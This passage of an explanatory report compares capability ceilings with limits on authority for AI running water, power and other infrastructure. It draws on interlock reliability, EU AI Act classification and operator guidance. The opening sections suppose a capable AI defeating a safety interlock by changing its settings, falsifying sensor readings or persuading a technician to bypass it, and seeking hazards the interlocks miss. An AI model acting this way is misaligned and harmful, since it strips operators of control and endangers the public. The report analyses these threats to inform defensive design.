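If β is only 1%, the rate is about 0.022 overflows a year, or one every 45 years instead of every 500. A switch ten times as reliable would lengthen the interval only to about 50 years, because the shared fault causes nearly all the overflows.

A very capable AI could increase β deliberately. If the interlock is a small computer on the plant's network, the AI might change its settings. It might also falsify the readings the interlock uses, or persuade a technician to bypass it during maintenance. If the AI defeated the interlock every time, β would be 1 and the tank would overflow twice a year, as if there were no interlock.

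In 2017, human attackers used software now known as Triton to reprogram the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. They were discovered after their tampering shut the plant down. The controllers had a physical key that could block such changes, but someone had left it in the position that allowed them.

A capability ceiling could therefore add protection that an interlock does not. The vibration model cannot reprogram a safety controller or talk to a technician, so β depends only on ordinary shared faults. A float switch with no network connection also prevents remote tampering, without any limit on the AI, but a more capable AI could still persuade a technician to wedge the float in place.

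A ceiling on intelligence might also help with hazards that the engineers did not foresee. For example, an AI could burst a pipe by repeatedly opening and closing a valve, without overfilling the tank. A narrow controller might do this by accident, but a clever one with a harmful goal could search for hazards the interlocks don't cover.

Designers can also weaken an interlock's independence. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers both using AI to design safety functions and using ordinary safety functions to guard AI-controlled equipment. If a company used the same model to write the software for a pump controller and its interlock, the same error could end up in both.

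*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a design that better separates the AI from the emergency shutdown. The AI predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread and shows the result to the operators. The shutdown uses conventional logic and does not depend on the AI, so a fault in the AI cannot disable it. A wrong prediction could still lead an operator to send someone into danger.

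### Official guidance for operators

In December 2025, CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partner agencies advised that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they may be too unreliable and can invent plausible but false information. Using a less intelligent model would not solve this problem, nor would using a more intelligent one that still guessed.

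Most of their other advice concerns how much authority the AI has and how it connects to the plant. They recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved. They want operators to be able to turn off the AI features in products they buy. They prefer that the plant send data out to the AI instead of giving the AI permanent access to its network. Operators should also decide in advance how badly the AI must perform before they return to conventional automation or manual control.

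The agencies acknowledge that human supervision has limits. If AI controls equipment directly, a problem can get worse before anyone notices. False alarms can also wear operators out. Suppose a model checks a generator every hour, detects 99% of faults, and raises a false alarm on 1% of its checks. If the generator has one real fault a year, the operators will get about 88 false alarms for each real one, and they may well ignore the real alarm.

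Thapa and colleagues use the term "bounded deployment" for AI with limits on its authority, its connections and how far any damage it does can spread. The AI must also ask for human approval at certain points, and operators must be able to undo what it has done. The definition doesn't limit the AI's intelligence, so a utility could use a very capable model as long as these restrictions held.

The guidance is only advice, so a utility that ignores it does not face a penalty. European law goes further.

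### The EU AI Act

The AI Act classes a system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic, or in critical digital infrastructure. High-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, record keeping, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Most of these requirements set minimum standards or require controls, and none caps the system's intelligence.

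In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties for infrastructure from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026). Systems that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A private water company could therefore keep an old system for many years without meeting the new requirements, which gives it a reason not to redesign it.

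The regulation also narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now has a safety function if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. Any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety also counts, but AI that only improves efficiency or convenience does not. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contrasts energy-saving software, whose failure would only waste energy, with AI that detects dangerous overheating and shuts the equipment down.

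The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give more examples. They date from May, before the new definition became law.

| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| A pressure sensor that uses AI in a water network | A model that forecasts electricity demand |
| AI that adjusts traffic lights | AI that analyses traffic but does not change the lights |
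| AI that detects anomalies on a grid to support decisions about stability or shutdown | AI that detects anomalies on a grid for an operator to check |

The two descriptions of grid software are hard to tell apart, because an operator who checks an anomaly may then have to decide whether to order a shutdown. The draft also excludes AI that forecasts imbalances on the grid. The Commission accepts that a bad forecast could affect stability and interrupt supply, but says the link to harm is not direct. A language model that explains fault reports might be excluded for a similar reason, even if its advice could lead an engineer to open the wrong breaker.

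Under the draft, a system is high-risk only if the national government has formally identified the company using it as critical. The same pump software could therefore be high-risk at one water company and not at another. This makes sense for preventing large-scale harm, but it would be strange in a rule about intelligence, because the software is equally intelligent at both companies.

The draft also advises considering any backup that could prevent the harm. An AI behind a good interlock might then have fewer legal duties than the same AI without one, which follows the logic of the tank example and gives companies a reason to install interlocks. But the paragraph on backups includes no test of whether they are independent of the AI, so a company could get credit for a backup that shares a sensor with it.

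### Aviation and nuclear power

EU law treats aviation and nuclear energy separately. When the Commission writes aviation rules, it must consider the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems without interfering with the existing certification system. The draft guidelines exclude AI safety components in nuclear energy production from the infrastructure category because other treaties and laws cover nuclear safety.

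The regulators sort AI mainly by autonomy. In 2024 the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, published guidance on AI that assists people and AI that works with them as a team, leaving more autonomous AI for later. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used a similar scale in its 2023 AI plan, from systems that offer information to systems that operate by themselves.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) instead distinguished, in its 2024 roadmap, between AI that finishes learning before it enters service and AI that keeps learning in use. The first kind is easier to approve because engineers have tested the same system that flies. None of these documents gave general permission for AI to fly an airliner or run a reactor, and none limited how intelligent it could be.

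### Is there a law that caps capability?

No law appears to cap the capabilities of AI systems that run infrastructure. The AI Act's threshold for training compute comes closer to a cap than its infrastructure rules do, but a developer whose model exceeds it only takes on more duties.

The closest proposal to an intelligence cap is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress. Transformer reported in December 2026 that the draft would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. These limits would apply to the companies that develop the most advanced AI, and would not cap the intelligence of the software in a waterworks. Even with slower growth, AI would eventually pass any fixed level.

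### Comparing a ceiling with limits on authority

The next table compares a ceiling on general abilities, such as programming and persuasion, with limits on what an AI can change.

| Question | Ceiling on general abilities | Limits on authority |
|---|---|---|
| Can a rule specify it? | Yes, as a list of tasks the system must fail, though the list may miss something | Usually, as a list of permitted commands, ranges and connections |
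| Can an inspector test it? | Easily for a small narrow model, but only roughly for a language model | Often directly, by trying a forbidden command |
| Can a regulator enforce it? | Only with new tests after each significant update | Partly through hardware, though staff can add connections or bypass it |
| Does it stop runaway automation? | Very little | Often, if the limit covers the hazard and acts in time |
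| Does it stop loss of control? | Largely, for the utility's own AI, if the ceiling is low enough | Only while the AI cannot get around the limit |

Limits on authority are easiest to specify for physical equipment. "The inlet valve must close at 4.7 metres" is much less open to dispute than "the system must be unable to persuade an employee". These limits help less when an AI gives advice. It has no formal authority over the equipment, but if engineers accept 99% of its recommendations without checking them, it effectively makes 99% of those decisions.

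An inspector can send the valve a forbidden command and confirm that it stays shut, but this does not prove that the AI has no other route to the valve, such as a forgotten maintenance connection. Proving that no such route exists is a little like proving that a model cannot write a program, since both require ruling out something nobody has found. Ruling out a route is still much easier than ruling out a program in a small plant, where an engineer can trace every cable.

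Lee and colleagues make a related distinction in their work on safety cases, between claims about a system's constraints and claims about its capabilities. A utility that relies on a float switch makes a claim about constraints. When someone discovers that the AI can do something new, the utility has to revise that claim only if the new ability could defeat the switch.

Enforcement depends partly on whether the limit is in software or physical equipment. A software permission is easy to change, and an engineer under pressure may give an AI more access for one urgent job and forget to remove it. If a mechanical stop prevents a valve from opening more than halfway, someone needs a spanner to change it. But physical limits are inconvenient when circumstances change, for example if firefighters suddenly need the full flow.

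Limits on authority work against runaway automation because they reduce the damage a faulty system can do each minute, or stop the system. Reaching a limit has to trigger some action, which Knight Capital's $2 million limit failed to do. Limits also have to suit the whole network, because if every pumping station shuts down at the same sign of trouble, the town may lose its water even though each station has protected its own pumps.

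Against loss of control, a ceiling restrains only the utility's own AI, whereas a float switch closes the valve whoever sent the bad order.
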